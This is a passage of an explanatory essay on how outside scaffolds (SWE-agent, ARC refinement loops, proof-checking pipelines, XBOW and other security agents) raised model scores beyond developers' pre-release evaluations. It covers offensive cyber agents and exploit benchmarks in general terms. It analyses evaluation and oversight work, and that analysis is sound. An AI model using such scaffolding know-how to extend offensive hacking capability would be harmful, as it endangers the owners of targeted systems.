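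The argument that outsiders had overtaken OpenAI's schedule is stronger for tools. The company was widening access gradually to study real use, and for safety it had limited its browser plugin to reading pages and cut its code interpreter off from the internet. A week after the plugin announcement, AutoGPT's users could avoid both limits and combine web access with code execution on their own machines, using the same underlying model. OpenAI's restrictions still protected the many ChatGPT customers who would never install a program from GitHub, but the company could not learn from a restricted release what the most adventurous users would do.

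OpenAI still had some control over GPT‑4's release. It ran the model and could close accounts or change how GPT‑4 responded. The API's waiting list was meant to manage capacity, and the company had never promised to keep API customers from building agents. But it could no longer introduce tools one at a time to people who could write code or copy someone else's.

Latent Space drew a similar lesson in an April 2023 essay, whose closing notes included the worry that autonomous agents would mean there was no longer an off switch. That worry was overstated for programs that stopped working without OpenAI's API. The essay also suggested that people were calling for the wrong kind of pause, and floated a pause on fleets of AI workers until there were well-developed rules for them and good ways to observe what they did. Such a pause would have been hard to enforce because BabyAGI was short enough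 to retype in an afternoon. Restrictions would have had to apply to the API or to what agents were allowed to do.

### The same model family a year later

Better scaffolds later got much more out of GPT‑4. The clearest example is SWE-agent, which researchers at Princeton University released in 2024. They tested it on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source Python projects. An agent solves an issue if its changes pass the project's tests.

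In the earlier approach, retrieval, a program searched for files that looked relevant, put them in a single prompt and had the model write a fix in one go. With GPT‑4 Turbo, a later version of GPT‑4 with a much larger context window, this solved 1.31% of the issues. SWE-agent solved 12.47% with the same model.

The loop accounted for only part of this. On a smaller set of 300 issues, retrieval solved 2.7%, a loop with an ordinary command line solved 11%, and SWE-agent solved 18%. SWE-agent's designers had adapted the commands and the display of their results to GPT‑4's weaknesses. It showed a file 100 lines at a time. Showing whole files instead lowered the success rate from 18% to 12.7%, which suggests that too much irrelevant text was a problem even in a large context window. The editor also rejected changes that introduced Python syntax errors, so the model had to correct them before moving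 on. Without this check, the success rate was 15%.

These changes addressed some of the faults that had stopped AutoGPT by filtering what went into the prompt and catching certain mistakes before later steps built on them. They arrived about a year after GPT‑4's launch, long after OpenAI had opened the API to everyone. A developer that had measured GPT‑4 Turbo's skill at repairing software only with retrieval would have underestimated it by about 11 percentage points.

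The March 2023 model had a much smaller context window and would probably have scored below that figure in the same scaffold. SWE-agent also still failed on seven of every eight issues. But OpenAI kept GPT‑4 in its API until October 2026, so outsiders had more than three and a half years to look for better ways of using it, while OpenAI's testers had only months before launch.

### Training for long jobs

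Agent loops became dependable enough for long tasks mainly when the models improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a METR study, tracked this improvement using the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model succeeds at it in 50% of attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The study attributed the progress to better reasoning and tool use, and to greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks.

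Developers later trained models directly in the abilities that AutoGPT had needed and GPT‑4 had mostly lacked. In this training, a model attempts a task many times in a loop with real tools, and an automatic check scores each outcome. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in successful attempts more likely. Over many tasks, this reinforces reading error messages properly, trying something else after a failure and stopping when the job is done. In 2023, scaffold developers could put instructions to do all of this in the prompt, but GPT‑4 followed them unreliably.

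Because errors compound over steps, a gain in reliability that would hardly be noticeable in a single answer lets an agent finish much longer jobs. With a 95% success rate per step, an agent has an even chance of finishing a job of 13 or 14 steps. At 99%, it has the same chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps, which is five times as long. A scaffold can catch errors, as SWE-agent's editor did, but someone has to foresee each kind of error and write a check for it. Training can improve the model's response to errors that no programmer foresaw.

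This did not make agents uniformly reliable. The METR study also found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are roughly five times shorter than those they complete half the time. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, they would be only about three times shorter. So length is not the only thing that makes a task hard, and models still fail at some short ones. They also did much worse on messier, less structured tasks, which are closer to running a business, as people asked AutoGPT to do.

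Kinniment and colleagues had expected further training to help in this way, and Latent Space had predicted in 2023 that reliable planning would probably need better models. Once developers trained their models for long jobs, they also had less reason to be surprised by how the models performed in a simple agent loop, because training a model in such a loop requires watching it work there before outsiders get access.

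## Generate, check and revise: outside scaffolds on reasoning tests

SWE-agent improved GPT‑4 Turbo's results by changing how the model read and edited files. Other outside builders wrote scaffolds that check the model's answer, give the model feedback on what was wrong and prompt it for a better one, often several times. ARC Prize (2025), a non-profit that runs a series of puzzle tests and is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, calls this a refinement loop and named 2025 the year of it.

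Each ARC-AGI puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the harder version released in 2025. Leading models scored under 5% on it early that year, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

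### Drafting a rule in code

*Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes one such loop. The scaffold begins with a short Python function that returns the grid unchanged. It runs this function on the examples, then sends the model the examples, the new grids, the function and a rendering of the function's output with the wrong cells highlighted. The model describes the hidden rule in words and writes a new function to implement it.

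The scaffold runs the new function too, scores it mainly on how many cells it gets right, and adds it to a collection. It then picks a function from the collection, favouring high scores, and prompts the model to revise it. If a function mirrors a shape correctly but leaves it blue instead of red, the next prompt highlights only those cells. Some prompts request a small correction and others a new interpretation of the puzzle. A quarter of the time, the scaffold gives the model three earlier functions to combine. The loop ends when two functions pass a target score, or after at most 16 rounds, and the scaffold submits the two best answers that differ from each other.

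This works well because the check takes little compute and needs no judgement. But it is incomplete, since many functions can fit the examples and still produce different outputs for the new grid. In one puzzle, all three examples have a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One of the new grids has a yellow line that stops short of the edge, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A function that relies on a red line fails the test despite fitting every example. For this reason, Imbue bases only 90% of the score on the examples. Another 7% comes from a model's rating of how well the function suits the new grids, and 3% from the simplicity of the code.

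According to Chollet and colleagues, current reasoning systems can reliably automate a type of task under two conditions: the model must have enough relevant knowledge, and the task must provide feedback that a program can verify. Some harmful tasks meet the second condition much better than others. Someone testing an attack on a copy of a server soon knows whether it worked, but a propagandist has to rely on the opinions of people or of another model.

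### Poetiq's result on ARC-AGI-2

Outsiders were using such loops on the first version of the test in 2024. Ryan Greenblatt scored 43.0% that June, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, with a program that had a model write and refine thousands of candidate programs per puzzle. ARC Prize reported that in December Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% with Claude Sonnet 3.5, which scored 14% by itself. Berman's scaffold generated up to 500 functions per puzzle.

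The startup Poetiq did the same for a much stronger model on the harder test, ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025 ARC Prize verified that Poetiq's scaffold had raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. Google's own enhanced version, Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 45%. TechTalks reports that Poetiq integrated Gemini 3 within hours of its release. The scaffold has the model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, returns any errors for correction and combines several independent runs. It also audits its own work and stops once the answer seems good enough.

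The loop raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31, but Deep Think cost $77.16. The cost per solved puzzle was about $2.60 for Gemini 3 Pro alone, $57 with Poetiq's scaffold and $171 for Deep Think. Running all 120 test puzzles through the scaffold would cost less than $4,000. A small company could therefore outperform the developer's best product on this test for far less than the cost of training a model.

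ARC Prize measured the 54% on its semi-private set. The puzzles in this set are unpublished, but some may have leaked because ARC Prize has sent them to AI companies' APIs during testing. Under its current policy, ARC Prize staff audit a submission's code and run it themselves, and they accept an ARC-AGI-2 score only if it is within 3 percentage points of the result on public puzzles. Under the same policy, ARC Prize tests models on their own without any tools, including code execution. Poetiq's 23-point gain therefore combines the effects of repeated revision and of being able to run programs.

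Training data may have helped too. When ARC Prize tested Deep Think, the model used the correct colour names for the numbers in the grids, although the prompt never mentioned colours. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data, but could not tell how much this raised scores. Such exposure makes each of Gemini 3 Pro's two scores harder to trust, but it matters less for the difference between them because the same model produced both.

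Later that month Poetiq announced 75% with OpenAI's GPT‑5.2 at its X-High setting, for under $8 a puzzle. Poetiq measured this score itself on the public set, as it noted when it announced new funding. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, remarked that the system exceeded the human baseline, which is an average score of 60%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that, by Poetiq's own analysis, many models do much worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones. Poetiq expected a smaller drop on ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are closer in difficulty. The 75% is still weaker evidence than the 54%, and the two scores aren't directly comparable because both the model and the test set changed.

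Imbue used one loop with three models on the public set. Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download, rose from 12.1% to 34.0%, Gemini 3 Flash from 34.0% to 61.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 88.1% to 95.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, gained the fewest percentage points, partly because it had the fewest failures left to fix. The loop eliminated about 59% of its failures, compared with 42% of Flash's and 25% of Kimi's. By then, in February 2026, an updated Deep Think scored 84.6% without any outside scaffold.

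### Proofs with no answer key

A mathematical proof written in ordinary language is harder to check than a grid because a program can't confirm it by running it, so a loop for proofs needs a critic. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used the same model to write and critique proofs for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils.

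Their scaffold first instructs the model to write a rigorous solution, or to state that it has only a partial one. The model then reviews and improves its draft. A separate prompt tells it to grade the result line by line and list the problems, distinguishing errors that break the argument from steps that lack justification. The model may delete mistaken criticisms from this list before it revises the proof and grades it again. The scaffold accepts a proof only when it passes five gradings, and rejects it if serious faults keep turning up.

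Grading five times can make up for a mediocre grader if its mistakes are independent. A grader with a 20% chance of missing a given error would miss it all five times only about 0.03% of the time. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a model that can't recognize why a step is wrong may accept it every time. Huang and Yang had no measured error rate for their grader, though in their experience it seldom missed critical errors.

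The loop also got around Google's limit on reasoning, which was 32,768 tokens per request for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first draft almost always used the full allowance, and each later request provided another. A developer that tests a model with one request per problem may therefore be measuring the effect of its own token limit as well as the model's ability.

With this scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The baseline came from MathArena, which tests models on recent mathematics contests. MathArena had the model write 32 solutions to each problem and pick the best for human graders, and the selected solutions scored 31.6%. Grok‑4 and GPT‑5, which had baselines of 21.4% and 38.1%, also solved five problems with Huang and Yang's scaffold.

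These figures do not show how much revision alone helped. Huang and Yang ran the procedure as many times as they needed to get a correct solution, so the two methods were not given equal amounts of computation. They also gave hints for two problems in their first experiments, such as suggesting mathematical induction for one. They later got solutions without the hints, using the same code but more computation.

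In a second test, MathArena ran Huang and Yang's published code on a 2025 contest for university students that took place after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the scaffold, which would have placed it 92nd and 3rd among 434 human contestants. This is stronger evidence than the Olympiad result because the builders neither chose the problems nor ran the test.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 21 July that an advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think had reached gold-medal standard under contest time limits, so the outside result did not catch Google unawares. Huang and Yang also wanted to use Deep Think and the strongest versions of Grok and GPT‑5, but none was available through an API. Whatever the companies' reasons, keeping these models off the API delayed outside scaffolding of them.

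### More often, or more problems?

*We didn't learn much from the IMO*, a commentary from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, argues that Deep Think only realised potential already visible in models on the market. Months earlier, its author had judged that some available models had much of what hard Olympiad problems require and needed only minor improvements. Huang and Yang likewise describe their scaffold as turning latent ability into finished proofs. All three of their models failed on Problem 6 however often the scaffold made them revise, which supports this view.

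MathArena's baseline cannot settle the matter, because its 31.6% score depended on the model choosing its best attempt at each problem, and the model may have passed over correct proofs. To find out, someone would have to grade all 32 attempts at every problem.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, made that comparison on tasks that are easier to mark. They distinguish more frequent success on tasks already within reach, which they call elicitation in a narrower sense than the usual one, from expansion, which means solving tasks that were previously out of reach. To estimate pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, they run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

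1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n are all failures. For a task with 4 successes in 64 runs, pass@1 is 6.25%, pass@10 is about 50% and pass@64 is 100%. Averaging over the tasks gives the score for the whole test.

A hypothetical test of ten tasks shows why one value of k is not enough. With the old scaffold, a model solves each of five tasks one time in ten and never solves the others, so its pass@1 is 5%. If a new scaffold raised the success rate on those five tasks to 80%, pass@1 would rise to 40%, but pass@64 would stay at about 50%. If the new scaffold instead left those rates unchanged but let the model solve a sixth task one time in ten, pass@1 would rise only to 6%, but pass@64 would rise to about 60%.

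### LawBench and a missing page

Kim and colleagues automated scaffold building with a coding agent running Claude Opus 5. The agent read earlier versions of a scaffold, along with their scores and logs, and proposed up to 40 revisions. The scaffolds used small open models whose weights never changed. For comparison, the researchers ran the original scaffold with either a larger model from the same family or the same model with more reasoning.

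One test, LawBench, asks the model to identify the criminal charges in each of 100 cases. The original scaffold gave the model labelled examples, while the new one retrieved relevant material for each case. With OpenAI's GPT‑OSS‑20B, the new scaffold raised pass@1 from 18.86% to 44.00%, a gain of 25.14 points, but raised pass@64 only from 53% to 56%. It solved seven cases that the original never had, but failed on four that the original had solved. Cases that both scaffolds could solve accounted for 21.02 of the 25.14 points. The larger GPT‑OSS‑120B, using the original scaffold, scored only 27.95% at pass@1, but it moved ahead of the smaller model with the new scaffold at 11 attempts and reached 60% at pass@64.

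One question in HotpotQA, a test of questions that require information from more than one Wikipedia article, depended on an article about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold searched once, then reworded the question for its second search. It did not find the article in any of 128 runs, and the model answered that its material did not mention the producer. The new scaffold used its second search to look up the intermediate subject that the first search had identified. It found the article in 125 of 128 runs, and the model answered correctly in 122. Both scaffolds used the same model and search engine.

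Scoring can also make a scaffold look better than it is. HotpotQA's usual exact-match rule marks "Marcy Playground was formed first" as wrong when the expected answer is "Marcy Playground". The larger of two Qwen3 models scored below the smaller one under that rule. Kim and colleagues accepted such answers so that a scaffold could not gain much just by shortening the model's answers.

### Hard tasks

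On the hard questions in HotpotQA, no selected scaffold let the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat the 32-billion-parameter model at any number of attempts. The smaller model solved 70.73% of them at least once in 128 attempts with the original scaffold and between 70.73% and 73.17% with the new ones, while the larger model solved 78.05%. None of the 40 candidate scaffolds from one run of the search beat the larger model either. These percentages fit a set of only 41 questions, so the larger model's lead amounts to two or three questions. But the gap persisted when the researchers repeated the search with more emphasis on hard questions. Pass@1 rose from 56.88% to 59.28%, almost level with the larger model, while pass@128 remained at 73.17%.

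AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, left more room for improvement. On its hard tasks, the new scaffolds raised pass@128 from 82.54% to between 88.89% and 92.06%. The same model also reached 92.06% with the original scaffold and more reasoning. A scaffold can change what the model sees next in both HotpotQA and AppWorld, but it has much less opportunity to do so in LawBench.

A developer might therefore use a larger unreleased model, or more reasoning, as a rough guide to what outsiders will get from the model it plans to release. Outsiders could still exceed that level. With a new scaffold, GPT‑OSS‑20B solved 89.00% of all HotpotQA questions within 128 attempts, compared with 85.33% for GPT‑OSS‑120B with the old one. A developer about to release its largest model also has no larger one to compare it with.

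Scaffolds don't always carry over to new subjects. When Kim and colleagues moved a scaffold they had tuned on LawBench and two other tests to three unfamiliar tests, pass@64 fell by 6.00, 8.00 and 11.33 points. One of its prompts allowed several labels per answer, which suits criminal charges but not banking questions that each have exactly one correct label.

### What a developer could find out by sampling

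Before release, a developer can run its own scaffold many times on each task. On LawBench, 64 attempts per case would have shown that GPT‑OSS‑20B could solve 53 of the 100 cases at least once, so a later jump in pass@1 to 44% with the new scaffold would have been no great surprise. The same holds for the other two tests used to tune the new scaffold. On medical diagnosis, the original scaffold's pass@64 was 95.75%, and the new one's pass@1 was 84.66%. On a chemistry test, the figures were 28.00% and 9.64%. On all three tests, the simple scaffold's pass@64, unlike its pass@1, gave a safe upper estimate of what a better scaffold would later achieve in a single attempt.

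This requires a quick way to mark thousands of attempts, which exists for grids and software tests but not for proofs that need human graders. It also works poorly on long jobs. If a job has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole job about once in a thousand attempts, so 64 attempts would most likely all fail. A scaffold that checked each step and raised the success rate per step to 95% would finish the job about 60% of the time. The developer could have predicted this improvement only by testing the steps separately.

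Repeated sampling with the original scaffold would not have shown that the model could answer the *Blow Out* question. If 128 independent runs all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 2.3%, but only for that scaffold. With the changed search query, the success rate was 95%. A careful tester could still have learned from the failed runs, in which the model reported that information was missing. Supplying the missing article by hand would have shown whether the model could then answer.

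That remedy depends on knowing what is missing. Kim and colleagues kept the search engine fixed, and allowed four model calls and two searches per question in their main HotpotQA experiments. Relaxing the call and search limits did not raise average pass@128. The researchers did not let the coding agent connect new databases or specialist programs, which community builders can do.

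## Specialist tools: outside scaffolds in computer security

People who build scaffolds for security work put much of their effort into specialist tools. Security allows an unusually direct comparison between release tests and outside results, because a program can check success in both. Many of the tasks come from capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program or website to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. An agent passes one of these tasks only if it produces the flag.

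### What a specialist scaffold adds

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, began building a scaffold called Project Naptime in mid-2023. It imitates how a human researcher works (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). The model can look up any function in the target program's source code and see where else it is used, run Python scripts for exact calculations, and pause the program in a debugger to inspect its state. When the model reports success, a separate program checks whether the target crashed.

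XBOW, a startup that sells automated penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in a customer's systems), also divides the work among agents. A coordinator tracks what the system has learned about a website, decides which leads to follow, and sends out agents that specialise in different types of flaw. According to XBOW's *Agents Built From Alloys*, each of these agents typically gets 80 actions to demonstrate one type of flaw in one part of the site. After that, starting a fresh agent usually works better than continuing, because the old one has accumulated false assumptions. AutoGPT had no way to replace an agent with a fresh one when it got stuck.

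Both scaffolds also have a validator, which rejects false findings. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 places on a website, 10 of which have a flaw. It finds 8 of the flaws but also raises about 50 false alarms (5% of the sound places), so only 8 of its roughly 58 reports are real. If a validator catches 49 of the 50 false alarms, 9 reports remain, 8 of them real. XBOW's validators are sometimes language models and sometimes ordinary programs, according to its *The Road to Top 1*. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW prefers ordinary programs. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he advises against trusting a language model that reports a vulnerability.

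### Project Naptime and Meta's test

In April 2024, Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a set of security tests for language models. In the part on exploiting software, a model reads a short program with a planted flaw and has to supply an input that triggers it. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues concluded from the low scores that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt this kind of attack and defence.

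Two months later, Glazunov and Brand reported much higher scores with Naptime. The top score rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows, where an input is too long for the memory set aside for it, and from 24% to 76% on a more varied group of memory flaws. They criticised Meta's method because the model had to reply with only the input, without any reasoning, and could not test it on the program.

The conditions behind these pairs of numbers did not match. The 5% and the 100% both belong to GPT‑4 Turbo, but the first comes from single answers and the second from the best of 10 or 20 attempts. The 24% was apparently another model's score, since GPT‑4 Turbo had scored 16% in Meta's test of memory flaws. Google had also changed that test by adding a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, which by itself doubled GPT‑4 Turbo's score to 32%. Glazunov and Brand published enough detail for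 a fairer comparison:

| GPT‑4 Turbo's score | Alone, 1 attempt | Alone, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Memory flaws, with the error detector | 32% | 42% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, without an unintended easy solution | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

The Naptime scaffold greatly improved GPT‑4 Turbo's scores on buffer overflows. Without it, the model earned half marks at best on any task, however often it tried. On the other memory flaws, the scaffold added only 4 to 6 points in a single attempt. It helped more over 20 attempts because the model could test a different hypothesis in each run, while its unaided answers soon stopped improving.

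Weaker models gained less. GPT‑3.5 Turbo scored 19% on buffer overflows in 20 unaided attempts and 21% with Naptime, partly because it had trouble using several tools in a row. The wording of the task also affected scores. Neither Meta's prompt nor Google's original one mentioned that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. When Google added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

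Meta's low figure for buffer overflows therefore reflected a failure to elicit what the model could do, though Meta was testing another company's model. Any tester could have given the model room to reason and a chance to run the program, since neither idea was Google's invention. Glazunov and Brand did not consider Naptime dangerous. They thought such tools needed substantial progress before they would make a difference to a security researcher's daily work, much of which is finding the right place to look. Meta's test required little of that searching, because every program was short and contained a flaw.

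### Five weeks on InterCode-CTF

In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) report on open competitions held by their organisation, Palisade Research. They cite InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a practice site for high-school students, as another example of underestimated ability. They say earlier work had reported a score of 40% with GPT‑4o, and that Palisade reached 92% after five weeks.

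The 40% was GPT‑4's score, from a 2023 paper that came out before GPT‑4o existed. Palisade's own experiments, described in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), provide a better baseline. Palisade left out 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. On the remaining 85, GPT‑4o in an agent of the original design solved 26 in one attempt and 43 in ten. With Palisade's final design, it solved 79 in up to five attempts. The gain is still large against this baseline, from about half the tasks to more than 90%, with half as many attempts.

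The old design also gave a misleading ranking of the models. With it, GPT‑4 solved 40 of the 85 tasks in one attempt, more than GPT‑4o did, so a tester who relied on it would have thought GPT‑4o was the weaker model.

Palisade's changes were simple. The original agent saw only its last five actions, with each result cut to 500 characters, and stopped after ten turns. The new one saw its whole history and had 30 turns. It also had the software packages that the model had tried to use in earlier runs. Before each command, the model wrote down its reasoning, and partway through it made a plan. Using a stronger model, o1-preview, for the plan raised the total from 79 to 81. Turtayev and colleagues then undid the changes one at a time. Going back to ten turns left 77 tasks solved, and removing the extra packages left 78. Dropping an OpenAI API feature that keeps replies in a fixed format left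 73, the biggest loss among the scaffold's features.

Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. An agent told to submit flags without doing the tasks still got nine right, though most of those tasks were easy. Every score may therefore be too high, but leaked answers cannot easily explain why the same model did so much better with the new scaffold.

Five weeks of ordinary work produced this gain, so a developer could have found it before release. One developer, Google DeepMind, had run the test and reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks. Palisade didn't test Gemini, so nobody knows how much of that low score was due to the scaffold.

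### GPT‑5 and XBOW

OpenAI's tests of GPT‑5 in August 2025 were much better than either of these early ones. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model worked on a Linux computer with standard security tools and had many attempts at each task. On more than 100 public CTF challenges, it did about as well as its predecessor, o3. OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model must plan and carry out a whole operation. The main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, solved none of them unaided in 30 attempts at each. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of the easier scenarios twice.

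OpenAI concluded that the GPT‑5 series did not reach its threshold for high cyber risk. It added that the results were probably lower bounds, because more scaffolding or better elicitation could substantially raise them.

Eight days after the launch, XBOW announced that GPT‑5 had more than doubled its agent's performance. de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, gave several measures:

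- On XBOW's internal benchmark, the success rate rose from 55% to 79%.
- In the same limited time, the agent broke into nearly twice as many real targets.
- In a single run, the new agent found 70% of the flaws that the old one had found, while the old one found only 23% of the new one's.
- The median number of steps needed for a working exploit fell from 24 to 17.
- False alarms for one type of flaw, unauthorised reading of files, fell from 18% to none.

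Only the comparison of 70% with 23% implies more than a doubling. If both figures came from the same pair of runs, GPT‑5 found about three times as many flaws. On the benchmark, the success rate was only 1.4 times as high, although failures fell by more than half. XBOW designed the benchmark and ran the tests, and it had an interest in a dramatic result because it sells the product.

XBOW kept its scaffold fixed and changed the model. The old agent switched at random between Claude Sonnet and Gemini within one conversation, which XBOW had found worked better than either model alone. The figures therefore measure GPT‑5's advantage over that mixture inside XBOW's scaffold, not how much the scaffold adds to GPT‑5. Measuring that would require running GPT‑5 on the same tasks in a simple loop. XBOW also did not try OpenAI's cyber ranges, so its scaffold might have failed on those as well.

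Even so, the results suggest that OpenAI's tests missed a difference between GPT‑5 and o3. OpenAI rated the two about equal, but de Moor and Ziegler had got little out of o3 and considered GPT‑5 the biggest advance of any model they had tried. They credited its ability to write long, correct sequences of commands that explore a target and prepare for several possible outcomes. This ability is more useful in a long search than in a small puzzle. XBOW could see the difference within days because it had already built the tools, coordinator and validators, and had sent companies about 1,060 reports through HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws, often for a reward.

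### Were the flaws simple?

Several security specialists had questioned that record before GPT‑5. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins described such AI tools as strong on volume but not yet on business impact. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, pointed out that the flaws they find are relatively easy to test for and confirm with a program. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, disagreed with the characterisation and promised more complex examples.

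*Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), by a former security researcher building a competitor to XBOW, repeats a colleague's count that 90% of XBOW's score on HackerOne's leaderboard came from cross-site scripting, a common type of website flaw. XBOW had earned less than $40,000 in rewards, and its staff reviewed every report before sending it, as HackerOne requires.

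XBOW's own figures partly support the critics. Of the 885 reports that companies rated over 90 days, 589 were of medium or low severity, though 242 were high and 54 critical. The criticism concerns work done with older models, so it doesn't refute the improvement with GPT‑5. But de Moor and Ziegler did not report how severe the new findings were, which limits what the improvement shows. A system could find twice as many easily confirmed flaws in websites and still be unable to take over a well-defended network.

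GPT‑5 did not do well in every security scaffold. *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025* (2025) describes how a professional tester spent two and a half days running the model in Strix, an open-source scaffold, against websites with obvious flaws. GPT‑5 found one flaw, and only after the tester had pointed it to the right place. The tester admitted to being biased against AI and called the trial unscientific.

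### One model in several scaffolds

In December, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reported a controlled comparison of agents and ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 computers. The team's own scaffold, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that writes instructions for each subagent and a module that checks whether findings are relevant and reproducible. With GPT‑5 as the model, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points, OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored 38.6, and an academic scaffold called CyAgent scored 19.4.

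On Cybench, a set of CTF tasks, the gap almost disappeared. GPT‑5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They argue that ARTEMIS improves planning and execution without adding security knowledge. A CTF task leads the agent to one vulnerable system, whereas on the network the agent has to decide where to look and keep working. Codex stopped there in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for the full ten hours that counted toward the evaluation.

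The network scores come from single runs and give more weight to severe and technically difficult findings. By simple count, ARTEMIS had about six valid findings and the other two had about four each. But a developer that compared scaffolds only on CTF tasks would have seen almost no elicitation gap.

A specialist scaffold can also do worse than a general one. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues ran one mid-level model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks (*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, 2026). Claude Code and Codex, made for programming, each solved 15. CAI, a security scaffold from the researchers' own company, Alias Robotics, solved 7, though it had a limit of $10 per run. Several scaffolds together solved 19 when they shared their findings, compared with 17 when they ran side by side without sharing. That difference is small, and the company has a commercial interest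 in such combinations.

### What a longer stage would have caught

More time under the same rules would not have corrected Meta's result. Letting the model reason and use tools would have revealed much of the gain on buffer overflows without any outside users. Palisade's five weeks of work would fit into a long limited stage but not into the thirteen-day GPT‑5.6 preview, although a developer could do the same work before the stage begins.

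With GPT‑5, eight days would have been enough if XBOW had been an early user and had told OpenAI what it found. OpenAI did have one outside tester before launch, Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular. Pattern Labs gave the model 50 turns per challenge and found it better than o3. GPT‑5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. Irregular later described cases in which GPT‑5 identified the right path and then failed to follow it. OpenAI had noticed something similar on the cyber ranges, where gpt-5-thinking typically stopped earlier than the smaller model that outperformed it. Both observations suggested that the model might do better with a scaffold that kept it working.

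By April 2026, XBOW was in the select group with early access to GPT‑5.5 (Ziegler, 2026, *GPT-5.5*), so OpenAI could learn what its new model did in XBOW's scaffold before its general release. However, XBOW mainly tests websites, and the comparison on a mixed university network appeared four months after GPT‑5's launch.

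## How large the gains are, and whether stronger models still need scaffolds

A developer may know that its tests can understate a model's ability, but it still has to decide by how much. The evidence so far is mixed. Poetiq's scaffold added 23 percentage points to Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, while two security scaffolds running GPT‑5 scored almost the same on Cybench. Gains on different tests are also hard to compare, because five points may take far more ability on one test than on another.

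### Gains measured in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, and made the first systematic estimates with it. The gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match the improvement from an added technique. To calculate it, a researcher measures the performance of a model trained with compute C when it uses the technique, then estimates C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to perform equally well. The gain is C′/C.

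One of their examples is LATS, a scaffold that treats a task as a tree of possible actions, explores several branches, scores them and has the model reflect on its failures. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT‑3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT‑4 prompted with a few solved examples. Common estimates put the training compute at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT‑3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT‑4. GPT‑4 scored lower despite having ten times the training compute, so the compute-equivalent gain from LATS was more than 10. LATS also used about 80 times as much computation to answer each problem, because it tried five branches at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice per branch.

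Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Where a technique required further training, this typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so groups that could not afford to train a leading model could still improve one.

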